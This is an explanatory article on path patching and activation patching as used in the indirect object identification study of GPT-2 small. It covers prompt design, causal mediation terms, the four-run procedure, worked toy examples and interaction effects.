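# Path patching and the experimental method of the indirect object identification study

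## What the study examined and the terms it uses

Path patching is an experimental technique for finding how the parts of a neural network pass information to one another. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine-learning research that studies a trained network's internal computations to try to work out the algorithm they carry out. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the technique in *Interpretability in the Wild*, based on work at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory in California. They used it to explain how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, handles one narrow task in English. To their knowledge, their study was the largest attempt at the time to reverse-engineer, from input to output, a behaviour that a language model had learned in ordinary training.

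### The task

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that is not repeated, in this case "Mary". The opening clause names two people. The main clause repeats the name of one of them, the subject who does the giving, and stops just before the name of the other, the indirect object.

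Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Five tokens in the sentence need labels. IO is "Mary", S1 is the first "John", and S2 is the second. END is the final "to", the position from which the model predicts the next word. The token just after S1, here "went", also matters and is labeled S1+1.

Wang and colleagues chose the task because it uses real English and a person can write down a short solution: list the names in the sentence, cross out any that occur twice, and output what remains. They asked whether GPT-2 small does something similar, and which parts of the model it uses.

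A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The study's main measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name. Across 100,000 generated sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and scored the correct name higher 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 on a single prompt makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", because the ratio of two probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits.

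The mean probability of the correct name was 49%. At the average logit difference, "John" would get one or two per cent, so nearly all the rest goes to other words. The model is very good at choosing between the two names but much less certain that a name comes next. The logit difference measures only the choice between the names, which is mostly an advantage for this task. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a component that raises "Mary" and "John" equally leaves the logit difference unchanged, so the measure excludes components that only predict that some name comes next. The logit difference is also close to a plain sum of the contributions of the model's parts, unlike a probability. Its weakness, they note, is that it can grow because the wrong name's logit fell, even if the correct name's logit did not rise, so it is worth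 checking the two logits separately.

### The parts of GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small is a transformer with 12 layers, each containing 12 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP). At every token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the sum of an embedding for the token and an embedding for its position, and each layer adds to it:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_{j} h_{i,j}(x_i) + m_i$$

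where $x_i$ is the stream entering layer $i$, $h_{i,j}$ is head $j$ of that layer and $m_i$ is the output of the layer's MLP. Nothing overwrites the stream. What a head in layer 2 adds is still part of the sum when layer 11 reads it, unless some later component adds a vector that cancels it.

An attention head moves information from one position to another. It computes a query, a key and a value at each position, then compares each query with the keys at the same position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives that key's position, and researchers say that the head "attends" there. The head then takes the weighted average of the values, transforms the result, and adds it to the stream at the query's position. Queries and keys therefore determine where the information comes from, and values determine what it is. An earlier head can affect a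 later one by changing its queries, keys or values, and the IOI study examines these three routes separately.

An MLP processes each position separately, so it cannot move information between positions. Since the name "Mary" has to get from an early position to END, Wang and colleagues concentrated on the heads and left the MLPs running in all their main experiments. In this study, knocking out a component means overwriting its output with an average. The first MLP is indispensable, since knocking it out reverses the sign of the logit difference. Knocking out any other single MLP does little harm, but knocking out all the later ones together lowers the logit difference to −1.1. The reported circuit therefore consists of heads and depends on intact MLPs, whose contribution Wang and colleagues left for future work.

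After the last layer, the model rescales the residual stream at END (layer normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get the logits. The study names each head by its layer and its number within that layer, both counted from zero, so head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

The model's calculation can be drawn as a computational graph. The nodes are the terms of the calculation, such as embeddings, heads and MLPs, and the edges carry one node's output to another. Wang and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Their nodes are whole components, which are coarser than the "features" (meaningful directions in the model's internal space) that earlier work on circuits in vision models used. The graph is still dense because the residual stream links every head to every head in every later layer. This makes 9,504 pairs of heads, with three possible routes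 into the later head of each pair.

### Activation patching

Activation patching, the usual way to test whether a component matters, involves running the model on one prompt but replacing the component's output with its output from another prompt. To test head 9.9 at END, a researcher first runs the model on "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to" and stores the head's output. The researcher then runs the model on the Mary and John sentence, replaces head 9.9's output with the stored vector, and lets everything after it recompute from the altered stream. If the logit difference falls, the head was supplying name-dependent information that the model needed for the answer. The swap preserves whatever the two prompts share, such as their grammar, so the experiment does not test it.

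Heimersheim and Nanda list several other names for the technique, including interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis. They recommend against "causal tracing" because people also use it for one particular variant. Studies also differ in the direction of the swap. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) sets out the standard protocol, in which the researcher takes a stored activation from the prompt that works and inserts it into the prompt that does not. If the behaviour recovers, the component is sufficient to restore it. The IOI study mostly does the reverse, breaking a working prompt, so a drop in performance shows that the component was necessary.

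Activation patching cannot show how a patched head's effect reached the output, because everything downstream of the head responds and the logit difference measures only the combined result. Heimersheim and Nanda give two structures that it cannot distinguish. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B takes input from A and boosts or cancels the signal.

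### Total, direct and indirect effects

The vocabulary for separating these cases comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics. Pearl (2013), in the 2001 paper *Direct and Indirect Effects*, uses the example of a drug that causes headaches, which patients treat with aspirin. The aspirin also affects the disease. The drug's total effect is the difference it makes to the disease when patients take aspirin as they normally would. Its natural direct effect is the difference it makes when each patient takes only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. Its natural indirect effect is the difference made by withholding the drug but giving each patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken with it.

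The example carries over to a head in a transformer. Write $Y(z, m)$ for the logit difference when the head outputs $z$ and all the other components take the values $m$, both as they are on the original prompt. Let $z'$ be the head's output on the other prompt, and $m'$ the values that the remaining components take in response to it. Then

$$\text{total effect} = Y(z', m') - Y(z, m)$$

$$\text{direct effect} = Y(z', m) - Y(z, m)$$

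$$\text{indirect effect} = Y(z, m') - Y(z, m)$$

Activation patching sets $z'$ and lets $m'$ follow, so it measures the total effect but not the direct or indirect effect. If the logit difference falls by 1, the head may have acted entirely on the output or entirely through later heads. It may also have had a direct effect of −2, half of which a later component offset. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total in a linear system, but transformers are not linear, and Pearl shows that in general the effects need not add up this way.

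Natural effects are hard to measure in patients, because nobody can observe the same person both treated and untreated. Researchers can avoid this problem in a network by rerunning the same prompt as often as needed and setting any internal value by hand. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) explicitly treats the model's computational graph as a causal graph. It also points out that only a component working at the last position can have a direct effect on the prediction. In the IOI results, a head that works at S2 must therefore act through some later head that carries its output to END.

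Position does not always distinguish heads with different roles. Suppose one head at END copies "Mary" into the output, and another head at END makes the first less likely to copy "John". Patching either head lowers the logit difference, and both write to the same residual stream. To tell them apart, we have to keep the first head's output fixed while changing the second's.

Wang and colleagues count a path as direct if it avoids other attention heads, even if it runs through MLPs. McGrath and colleagues hold every other component fixed, including MLPs, so a "direct effect" in one study is not strictly comparable with one in the other.

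In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues applied this framework to gender bias in language models, including GPT-2 small. After "The nurse said that", their example model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. The total effect of replacing "nurse" with "man", measured as the proportional change in the ratio, was therefore about 92.6. To measure the indirect effect through a given neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set that neuron to its value for "man". For the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" and kept the neuron at its value for "nurse". They ran similar experiments on attention heads, using sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. In those experiments, changing 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads matched the effect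 of changing all of them, an early sign that a behaviour might depend on a small part of the model. They were also surprised to find that the direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total effect.

The two studies define the cause differently. For Vig and colleagues, the cause is the edit to the input, and the component is a mediator. In the IOI study, the cause is the change to a head's output, and the mediators are the later heads. Putting a component's value from one prompt into a run on another therefore measures an indirect effect in Vig and colleagues' terms and a total effect in the IOI study's terms. From here on, this report uses "total", "direct" and "indirect" as the IOI study does.

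Path patching generalises the earlier approach. It replaces the output of one component, the sender, only where that output reaches chosen inputs of other components, the receivers. Pearl had already defined the corresponding quantity, the effect transmitted through a selected set of paths, and had shown that it often cannot be determined from observational data. In a transformer, a few extra runs of the model are enough to compute it.

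### The circuit in brief

Wang and colleagues arrived at a circuit of 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | What the class does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the subject's name from S1 to the next token, S1+1 |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At S2, attend to S1 and signal that the name has occurred before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At S2, attend to S1+1 and give the same signal by another route |
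| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal from S2 to END and turn the name movers away from the subject |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At END, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At END, lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over part of the copying when the name movers are knocked out |

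The duplicate token, S-inhibition and name mover heads correspond to the three steps of the written solution. That solution does not require the negative heads. The study's speculative explanation is that they may make the model's predictions less confident, which would lower its loss when it is wrong.

The paper reports that the circuit makes up 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. This figure counts each head only at the position where it performs its function, out of about 2,300 pairs for a prompt of about sixteen tokens. The circuit includes 26 of the 144 heads, or 18%, and eight of those 26 matter mainly when other heads are missing.

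To repeat the study, a researcher first has to choose the comparison prompts, since every later number depends on them. The researcher then needs a way to measure the effect of a single path, and uses it to work backwards from the logits, finding at each stage which heads feed the ones already identified. Knockouts come next. They require a decision about what replaces a removed component, and in the original study they also revealed the backup heads. After these steps, the researcher has a complete circuit and can check it against the study's three criteria of faithfulness, completeness and minimality, test it as a claim about many paths at once, and try it on other tasks, prompts and models.

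## Choosing the comparison prompts

A patching experiment does not test what its two prompts share, so a head that produces the same vector on both shows no effect, however much the model depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds the components that respond to the difference between Merkel and Biden, but not components that respond to both prompts alike, such as any that make the model answer with a country.

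The choice of comparison prompt therefore largely defines the task, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. If the comparison replaces a name with a random one, they note, the experiment studies how the model prefers the indirect object to a random name rather than how it produces the indirect object at all. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, makes the same point and uses two comparisons, one that changes the letter of the correct option and one that changes its content.

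### How the researchers built the prompts

Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, such as "Then, B and A went to the PLACE. B gave a OBJECT to A". B stands for the subject and A for the indirect object, and the model has to predict the final A. In 13 of the templates B gives A something, and in the other two B says something to A. The names come from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words.

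Each template has two versions. In the BABA version, the subject comes first in the opening clause ("John and Mary"), and in the ABBA version, the indirect object comes first ("Mary and John"). Because the data includes both versions, a model that always output the first name, or always the second, would be right only half the time.

Every name, place and object is a single token, so two prompts from the same template have the same length, and each position has the same grammatical role in both. If "Mary" took one token and another name took two, every later token would shift by one position. A researcher copying a head's output from one prompt to the same position in the other might then overwrite information about a name with information about a verb.

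Averages over random samples from these lists can hide differences between names. The blog post *GPT-2 sometimes fails at IOI* reports a run of the model on all 9 million strings that fit the BABA templates and word lists, in which it failed for some names, including Lisa. The MIB benchmark uses a larger set, with 43 templates and 166 first names, and keeps some names and objects out of its public data to test whether results generalise.

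Wang and colleagues made the comparison prompts, called the ABC distribution, by filling the same templates with three unrelated names. "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to" keeps the grammar of the Mary and John sentence, but no name occurs twice, so there is no single correct answer. The replacement removes three pieces of information: which names are in the sentence, the fact that one of them occurs twice, and where the repeated name first occurred. This suits a broad search because a head that supplies any of the three can show an effect, but the effect alone is not enough to determine which one the head supplies.

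### What other changes would find

Narrower changes are possible. The original sentence names Mary, John and John, in that order. The last column of the table relies on later findings about what the heads do, which a researcher would not yet have at this stage.

| Change | Names in order | What varies | What stays fixed | Heads it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change all names (ABC) | Alice, Bob, Charlie | The names, and whether one repeats | Template, place, object | Heads that track only grammar, or predict only that some name comes next |
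| Exchange the names throughout | John, Mary, Mary | Which name has which role | Where the repeated name first occurs | Duplicate token and induction heads |
| Swap the roles, by changing S2 | Mary, John, Mary | Which name repeats, and where it first occurs | The opening clause | Previous token heads |
| Swap the positions of IO and S1 | John, Mary, John | Where each name first occurs | Which name has which role | Name movers |
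| Break the repetition, by changing S2 | Mary, John, Charlie | Whether a name repeats | The opening clause | Previous token heads |
| Add Gaussian noise to S2 | Mary, John, noise | Everything the token's embedding carries | All other tokens | Previous token heads |

None of the three changes to S2 can test what the model computes at earlier positions. Each token in GPT-2 can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so everything computed before the first altered token is identical in the two runs. The previous token heads act at S1+1, well before S2, so their outputs there are the same on both prompts and patching them has no effect.

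Name movers are hard to detect by patching when only the positions of the names change. The correct next word after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" is still "Mary", so a name mover should write "Mary" in both runs. Patching the heads that guide the name movers to the right position is more likely to have a large effect. *Some lessons learned from studying indirect object identification*, the research team's companion post, reports that patching S-inhibition heads between ABBA and BABA prompts causes a large drop in performance.

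Exchanging the names throughout has the opposite weakness. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses this exchange to disable the heads outside a chosen set, by replacing their outputs with those from the exchanged prompt. But any head outside the set that signals only the position where the repeated name first occurred would have nearly the same output on both prompts, so it would keep working.

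Mueller and colleagues use the label "ABC" for prompts in which only S2 becomes a third name (the fifth row of the table). In the original study's ABC prompts, all three names change, so results from the two sets of prompts are not directly comparable.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend making narrow changes to the prompt while searching for a circuit, because such changes help identify what each component tracks. They recommend confirming the circuit with prompts that vary everything mentioned in the hypothesis.

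### Noising and denoising

Noising, which the IOI study mostly uses, copies an activation from the altered ("corrupted") prompt into a run on the original ("clean") prompt to test whether the clean activation is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising copies a clean activation into a run on the corrupted prompt to test whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

Noising and denoising can identify different components of the same circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using two components. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together by raising the score of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising either component breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Denoising the neuron restores the answer, because its value from the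 clean prompt already reflects the head's output. Denoising only the head does not, because the neuron also needs "Peace", which is missing from the corrupted prompt.

Denoising can therefore find a cross-section of a circuit and miss the parts that feed into it. Noising instead misses components that have a working substitute, as *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) shows for idealised AND and OR arrangements.

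### Noise compared with token replacement

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measured how far such choices affect the heads that an experiment finds. They used denoising on 500 IOI prompts, restoring one head at a time at all positions, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. One corruption replaced S2 with the indirect object's name. Another added Gaussian noise to S2's embedding, scaled to three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. They also repeated the experiment with S1 and IO as the corrupted tokens, either adding noise to them or replacing them with random names. With the logit difference as the measure, they detected these heads:

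| Corruption | Heads that raised the logit difference | Heads that lowered it |
|---|---|---|
| S2 replaced with the IO name | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise added to S2 | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| S1 and IO replaced with random names | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise added to S1 and IO | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |

On this measure, which token was corrupted mattered much more than whether the corruption used noise or replacement. Corrupting S2 revealed three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. Corrupting S1 and IO revealed all three name movers and no S-inhibition heads. Every head in the table belongs to the published circuit, but no row includes more than eight of the circuit's 26 heads. Zhang and Nanda conclude that finding the full circuit required both path patching and extensive manual inspection.

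The S-inhibition heads probably disappear from the last two rows because of the denoising. Suppose the corrupted prompt is "When Alice and Bob went to the store, John gave a drink to". Restoring the S-inhibition heads directs the name movers to the position where "Mary" used to be, but "Alice" is there now, so they copy "Alice" and the difference between "Mary" and "John" hardly changes. But restoring a name mover's output writes "Mary" directly.

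Noise distorted the results more on other measures. When Zhang and Nanda used the probability of the correct name, or the divergence between the full output distributions, noise at S2 made head 0.10 look harmful to the task. In the original study, head 0.10 is a duplicate token head that helps with the task by attending from S2 to S1. This attention largely disappeared when noise altered the embedding at S2, and Zhang and Nanda suggest that the noise broke the mechanism they were trying to measure.

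They found signs of the same problem later in the model. On clean prompts, the name movers gave IO an average attention of 0.58. Replacing S2 with the other name preserved this pattern with the roles reversed, whereas noise left the attention split, with 0.26 on IO and 0.21 on S1. Restoring the values of the S-inhibition heads brought the logit difference to 1.04 after token replacement but only to 0.49 after noise, on a scale where 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is the clean run. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. They recommend token replacement wherever a suitable replacement exists, because it keeps the prompt an ordinary sentence and avoids the embeddings produced by noise, which are unlike any in the model's training.

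Even with a good comparison prompt, the wrong measure can miss relevant heads. When Zhang and Nanda used ABC prompts as the corrupted input, the probability of the original indirect object fell to 0.0005. Restoring a negative name mover could hardly lower it further, so the probability measure detected neither of the two negative heads. The logit difference, which can fall below zero, still detected both.

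### Separating position from name

ABC prompts show that the S-inhibition heads matter, but not what information these heads send to the name movers. Wang and colleagues considered two possible signals. A token signal would identify the repeated name, so that the name movers attend less to "John" wherever it occurs. A position signal would indicate where the repeated name first occurred, so that they attend less to that position whatever name is there. The two signals agree on every ordinary IOI prompt, and ABC prompts remove both.

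To separate them, Wang and colleagues built six datasets in which each signal could be changed independently. They took the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads from each dataset, inserted them into runs on the original sentences, and let the rest of the model recompute. They then fitted the resulting logit differences with a simple sum:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$$

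$S_{pos}$ is 1 if the position signal matches the original prompt and −1 if it points to the other name's position. $S_{tok}$ is 1 if the token signal matches, −1 if it identifies the other name, and 0 if it identifies an unrelated name. If the original names are Mary, John and John, the six cases are:

| Names in the source prompt | $S_{pos}$ | $S_{tok}$ | Measured | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
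| Mary, John, John | 1 | 1 | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Alice, Bob, Bob | 1 | 0 | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| John, Mary, Mary | 1 | −1 | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| John, Mary, John | −1 | 1 | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| Bob, Alice, Bob | −1 | 0 | −1.96 | −2.31 |
| Mary, John, Mary | −1 | −1 | −3.16 | −3.30 |

In the third row, for example, the position signal is correct and the token signal is inverted, so the formula gives 2.31 − 0.99 = 1.32, compared with a measured value of 1.77. In the fourth row, the position signal is inverted and the token signal is correct, so the formula gives −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32, compared with a measured value of −0.99.

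When the two signals conflict, the position signal determines which name gets the higher logit. Inverting the token signal alone roughly halves the logit difference, but "Mary" still has the higher logit. Inverting the position signal alone gives "John" the higher logit. With both inverted, "John" leads by almost as much as "Mary" originally did, so these four heads almost completely control which of the two names the model favours.

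Wang and colleagues report a mean error for the formula of 7% of the original logit difference, and the rounded values in the table give about 8%. All six measured values lie above the fitted ones, by 0.28 on average. Adding a constant of 0.28 to the formula would cut the mean error to about 0.10, or 3%. A small part of the preference for "Mary" could therefore be independent of the S-inhibition heads, although six averages are too few to settle that.

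The same datasets helped locate the source of the position signal. Patching the duplicate token and induction heads from prompts with an altered position signal produced at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads. Patching them from prompts with different names in the same positions produced less than 8% of that drop. These heads therefore seem to supply the position signal and very little of the token signal.

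The meaning of "position" here is less clear. Wang and colleagues took S-inhibition outputs from sentences with longer openings, which moved S1 and S2 later without changing the distance between them. The logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57, so the signal does not seem to depend on S1's absolute position. They suspect it encodes the distance from S2 back to S1. But the test did not vary that distance, so a signal that only distinguished the first name in the sentence from the second would have given the same result.

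## Measuring one path from a sender to a receiver

Heads in GPT-2 affect each other only through the shared residual stream, so a researcher cannot test whether one head feeds another by cutting a connection between them. Path patching instead uses two extra runs of the model. The first computes what the receiver would have produced if the sender's output had been different, and the second inserts that value into an otherwise normal run.

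### The four runs

Take the Mary and John sentence as the original prompt, and the Alice, Bob and Charlie sentence as the new one. The sender is a single attention head, and the receivers are one or more places in the model that come after it. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues give the procedure as four runs, A to D:

```
path_patch(original, new, sender, receivers):

  A: run the model on new, store every head's output
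  B: run the model on original, store every head's output

  C: run the model on original, but
       sender's output        = its value from A
       every other head's output = its value from B   (frozen)
       MLPs and layer norms   = recomputed
     store the value computed at each receiver

  D: run the model on original, but
       each receiver          = its value from C
       everything else        = recomputed

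  return logit difference in D - logit difference in B
```

Freezing a head means setting its output to the value it has on the same prompt in an unaltered run. In run C, freezing keeps the sender's new output from changing the other heads' outputs, so the change can reach a receiver only through the residual stream and the MLPs. A receiver usually belongs to a head whose output is also frozen, so the researcher stores the receiver's new value before that head's output is replaced.

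Run D uses the original prompt, with the sender restored to its original output. The stored receiver values are the only change, and every head and MLP after them computes its output as usual. Wang and colleagues compare the logit difference in this run with the logit difference in the unmodified model, and average the result over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

The procedure therefore isolates the link from the sender to the receiver, but not what happens after the receiver. If the receiver feeds five later heads, the result includes effects through all five. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) points out that existing techniques of this kind change a set of paths that share certain links, not a single path, and introduces a method that changes one complete path from the input embeddings to the logits.

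### Which receivers to choose

The study uses four kinds of receiver. One is the final state of the residual stream at END, which is the right receiver for finding heads that affect the logits directly. The other three are the query, key and value inputs of a later head, and the choice among them determines what kind of influence the experiment can detect.

| Receiver | What a change there can alter | Example from the study |
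|---|---|---|
| Final residual stream | The logits, with no other head in between | Any head at END |
| Query | Which positions the later head attends to | Heads at END, feeding the name movers |
| Key | How much attention a position attracts | Heads at S1+1, feeding the induction heads |
| Value | What the later head carries away from a position | Heads at S2, feeding the S-inhibition heads |

When the receiver is a head's query, run D overwrites only that query. The head's keys and values are unchanged, so any effect comes from a shift in its attention, not from a change in what it copies.

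The sender can affect the receiver only if it writes at the position where the receiver reads, because run C freezes every other head and MLPs cannot move information between positions. A duplicate token head that writes at S2 can therefore reach the S-inhibition heads' values at S2, but it cannot directly reach a name mover's query at END.

### A worked example

Suppose a model contains three heads, $h$, $p$ and $r$, each of which outputs a single number:

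$$p = 2h, \qquad r = h + p, \qquad y = r + 0.5h$$

Here $y$ is the model's output, which stands in for the logit difference. The sender $h$ is 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the new one. It affects the output by three routes, because $p$, $r$ and $y$ all take it as an input.

To measure the path from $h$ to $r$, the researcher first records $h = 0$ in run A, and $h = 1$, $p = 2$, $r = 3$ and $y = 3.5$ in run B. In run C, $h$ is 0 but $p$ stays frozen at 2, so $r$ comes to 2. In run D, $h$ is 1 again and $r$ takes its stored value of 2, which makes the output 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. The path is worth −1. The other experiments work the same way:

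| Experiment | $p$ | $r$ | $y$ | Change in $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, nothing altered | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | |
| Activation patching of $h$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3.5 |
| Path from $h$ to $r$ | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | −1 |
| Path from $h$ to $p$ | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | −2 |
| Path from $h$ to the output | 2 | 3 | 3 | −0.5 |

Activation patching gives −3.5 but doesn't show where it comes from. Path patching splits it into −1, −2 and −0.5, which add up to the same total because every step in this model is a weighted sum. The −2 for the path to $p$ includes the later step from $p$ to $r$, because run D lets $r$ change with $p$.

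Choosing $p$ and $r$ as receivers in the same experiment gives −1, not −3, the sum of the results for the two paths. Run C computed $r$ with $p$ frozen at 2, so the stored value of $r$ is 2, and run D inserts that value regardless of the new value of $p$. The new value of $p$ therefore cannot affect the output. The procedure ignores any influence that one receiver has on another.

This matters in GPT-2 small because the three name movers are in two layers. Patching the queries of all three together leaves out any effect that runs from a head in layer 9 into the query of head 10.0. Wang and colleagues give this as a reason for using ordinary activation patching to separate the position signal from the token signal. They wanted to include the interactions in which later name movers, backup heads and negative heads depend on earlier heads from the same classes.

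### Recomputing or freezing the MLPs

A "direct" path in the IOI study can run through MLPs, so it usually consists of several routes. Two MLPs, in layers 7 and 8, lie between head 7.9 and the query of head 9.9. The signal can skip both, pass through either one, or pass through both, so this path consists of four routes. Eight MLPs lie between head 0.1 and the values of head 8.6, and the signal can pass through any combination of them, so that path consists of 256 routes.

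The toy model shows how much this can matter. Suppose $p$ is an MLP instead of a head. Run C no longer freezes it, so when $h$ becomes 0, $p$ also becomes 0, and $r$ falls from 3 to 0. The measured effect of the path from $h$ to $r$ is now −3. The model's arithmetic is the same as before, but the researcher now counts $p$ as part of the connection instead of as a separate component.

If the researcher freezes the MLPs too, the only remaining route is the residual stream itself, and the toy result goes back to −1. *how to do patching fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this version "edge patching" to distinguish it from the version in the IOI study. Edge patching is simpler to carry out. With nothing else reacting between the sender and the receiver, the receiver's input changes by exactly the same amount as the sender's output:

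$$\text{new input} = \text{original input} + (\text{sender's new output} - \text{sender's original output})$$

A researcher can add this difference to the stream at the receiver without run C. This shortcut fails when the MLPs are recomputed, because the same MLP must then send the receiver an output based on the altered sender and send everything else its original output. Runs C and D keep these two outputs separate.

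The better version depends on what the researcher wants to explain. Recomputing the MLPs suits a study of attention heads because it counts whatever the MLPs make of a head's output as part of that head's effect. If later heads can use a signal from head 0.1 only after the first MLP has transformed it, edge patching would show little connection between head 0.1 and those later heads. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) kept the IOI study's rule for comparability when they repeated the analysis on the larger GPT-2 medium in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*.

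Because the IOI study does not treat MLPs as nodes of the graph, an MLP doing something essential never appears in its results. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, did treat each MLP as a node when they studied how the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". This let them change what the MLP of layer 10 contributes to the logits without changing what layer 11 receives from it. They could also test a longer path, from the attention heads of layer 10 through that layer's MLP to the logits. The IOI study's version would measure that path and the one that skips the MLP together.

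Layer normalisation raises a similar question. It divides the stream by a measure of its overall size before each component reads it, so removing a large vector makes the rest of the stream count for slightly more. Wang and colleagues recompute it, and this rescaling is part of their direct effects. If a researcher freezes both the MLPs and the scaling factor, a head's direct effect on the logit difference becomes a simple product:

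$$\text{direct effect} = \frac{(z' - z) \cdot (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}})}{\sigma}$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the head's original and new outputs at END, $\sigma$ is the original scaling factor, and the $u$ are the two names' unembedding vectors, with the normalisation's fixed weights folded in. In this fully frozen version the direct effects of different heads add up exactly. In the version that Wang and colleagues used, they need not.

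### Why the effects may not add up

Now put a limit on $r$ in the toy model, with all three components as heads again:

$$r = \min(h + p,\ 2)$$

On the original prompt $h + p$ is still 3, but $r$ stops at 2 and the output is 2.5.

| Experiment | $h + p$ at $r$ | $r$ | $y$ | Change in $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, nothing altered | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | |
| Activation patching of $h$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.5 |
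| Path from $h$ to $r$ | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Path from $h$ to $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Path from $h$ to the output | 3 | 2 | 2 | −0.5 |

The effects of the three paths now add up to −1.5, although the total effect is −2.5. The path from $h$ to $r$ appears to do nothing because of what researchers call saturation. It still delivers 1 to $r$, but $p$ alone supplies enough to reach the limit, so removing that 1 changes nothing.

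The effect of the hidden path depends on what else has changed. If the path to $p$ is intact, replacing the path to $r$ has no effect. If the researcher has already replaced the path to $p$, then $r$ is 1, and replacing the path to $r$ lowers it to 0. Both measurements are correct. The two paths partly duplicate each other, and a single number for each path cannot express that.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a way to measure the discrepancy for a whole component. They compare what is lost by noising the component with what is gained by denoising it:

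$$\text{interaction} = \underbrace{\left(Y_{\text{orig}} - Y_{\text{orig, noised}}\right)}_{\text{loss from noising}} - \underbrace{\left(Y_{\text{new, denoised}} - Y_{\text{new}}\right)}_{\text{gain from denoising}}$$

In the capped model, noising $p$ lowers the output from 2.5 to 1.5, a loss of 1. Denoising $p$ raises it from 0 to 2, because $p$ alone can bring $r$ to the limit. The interaction is 1 − 2 = −1, the same size as the gap between the three paths and the total. Without the cap, noising and denoising $p$ both change the output by 2, so the interaction is zero.

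Their general result explains when to expect a large gap. If the output is a smooth function of the residual stream, then

$$\text{interaction} = \delta_M^\top \, \bar{H} \, \delta_B$$

Here $\delta_M$ is how much the component's output differs between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ is how much everything that bypasses the component differs, and $\bar{H}$ is the average curvature of the function in between. The interaction disappears if either difference is zero, or if everything downstream is a weighted sum. GPT-2 has a lot of curvature because attention weights cannot exceed 1, a head multiplies those weights by its values, and layer normalisation and the MLPs are nonlinear. The residual stream also gives every component a bypass.

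On 1,000 IOI prompts paired with ABC prompts, the interactions in GPT-2 small were sometimes larger than the effects researchers usually report. Denoising head 9.9, one of the three name movers, raised the logit difference by 2.575, the largest gain of any head. Noising it lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, so ranking heads by noising would place it twelfth. Path patching from head 9.9 to the final residual stream avoids part of this problem because run C stops later heads from responding to the change, but the MLPs and the final normalisation can still distort the result.

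In the opposite kind of interaction, the effects of removing two components separately add up to more than the effect of removing both. This happens when the components work in series, because removing either one breaks the chain and removing the other as well does little further harm. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, induction or previous token head. In every pair, removing either head reduced the effect of removing the other.

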